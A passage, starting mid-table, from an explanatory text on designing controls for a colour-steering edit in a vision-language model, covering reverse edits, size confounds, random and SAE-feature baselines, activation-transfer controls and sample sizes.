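| What is it made of? | No change | No change | No change |
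| How many are there? | No change | No change | No change |

The tomato question distinguishes the colour from the word. Turning up a clarity signal should not change any of these answers because they were already correct, so she should also turn it down. That should cause more errors on all the questions, whereas a colour edit should still affect only colour.

The researcher should also run the edit in reverse. If it can turn red into blue but not blue into red, it may only be making blue more likely. Results from Tiwari and colleagues show why she should report, for each direction of the edit, the share of answers that changed out of those that could have.

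#### Equal object size

The colour edit should work when she compares objects of the same size. It may succeed less often on small objects, which may have a weaker colour signal to replace, but it should still beat the controls in every size group. If it works only on large objects, she can't claim to have found how the model represents colour in general.

The direction can also encode size if the red examples are mostly buses and the blue ones mostly cups. Steering might then change both "red" to "blue" and "large" to "small". Asking the steered model which of two objects is larger would test whether the equal mix of sizes had prevented this.

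#### Controls for the edit

A random direction of the same length is a useful minimum control, but it's easy to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along any given direction the model uses. Random SAE features are a harder control, especially if they fire about as often as the selected ones and ablating them removes the same amount of the activation. The random features in the MMLU study matched the selected ones in number and layer, but the paper doesn't describe matching the size of the edit.

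Directions for size, clarity and material, applied at the same length, would be an even stronger baseline. They affect the model's answers, so comparing against them would show whether the colour result depends on colour or whether any meaningful change would produce it.

She also needs a control for everything else that an activation from another photograph carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested for this problem in language models. In one case, removing a set of components damaged Qwen's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading component's original activations at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that component. Moving its activations from an addition problem to a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But moving activations between problems that required the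 same operation raised the corresponding score even more, by 1.338, so the transfer had carried general context rather than addition in particular.

The equivalent test for colour is to replace activations from one red object with those from another red object. If this changes the answer as often as using activations from a blue object does, the change doesn't depend on colour.

The "no change" results need a positive control. If material answers stay the same after a colour edit, the edit may be specific to colour, or the material question may be hard to influence at that layer. A researcher can tell these apart by checking whether an edit of the same length along a material direction changes the answers. The results also need enough tests. If none of 300 material answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1%, but if none of 20 changes, it could be as high as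 about 14%.

Some changes in material would be reasonable even if she had found a pure colour direction. If a grey spoon appears brown, a model may conclude that it's made of wood. She should therefore use objects like plastic chairs and painted doors, which can be red or blue without seeming to be made of something else.
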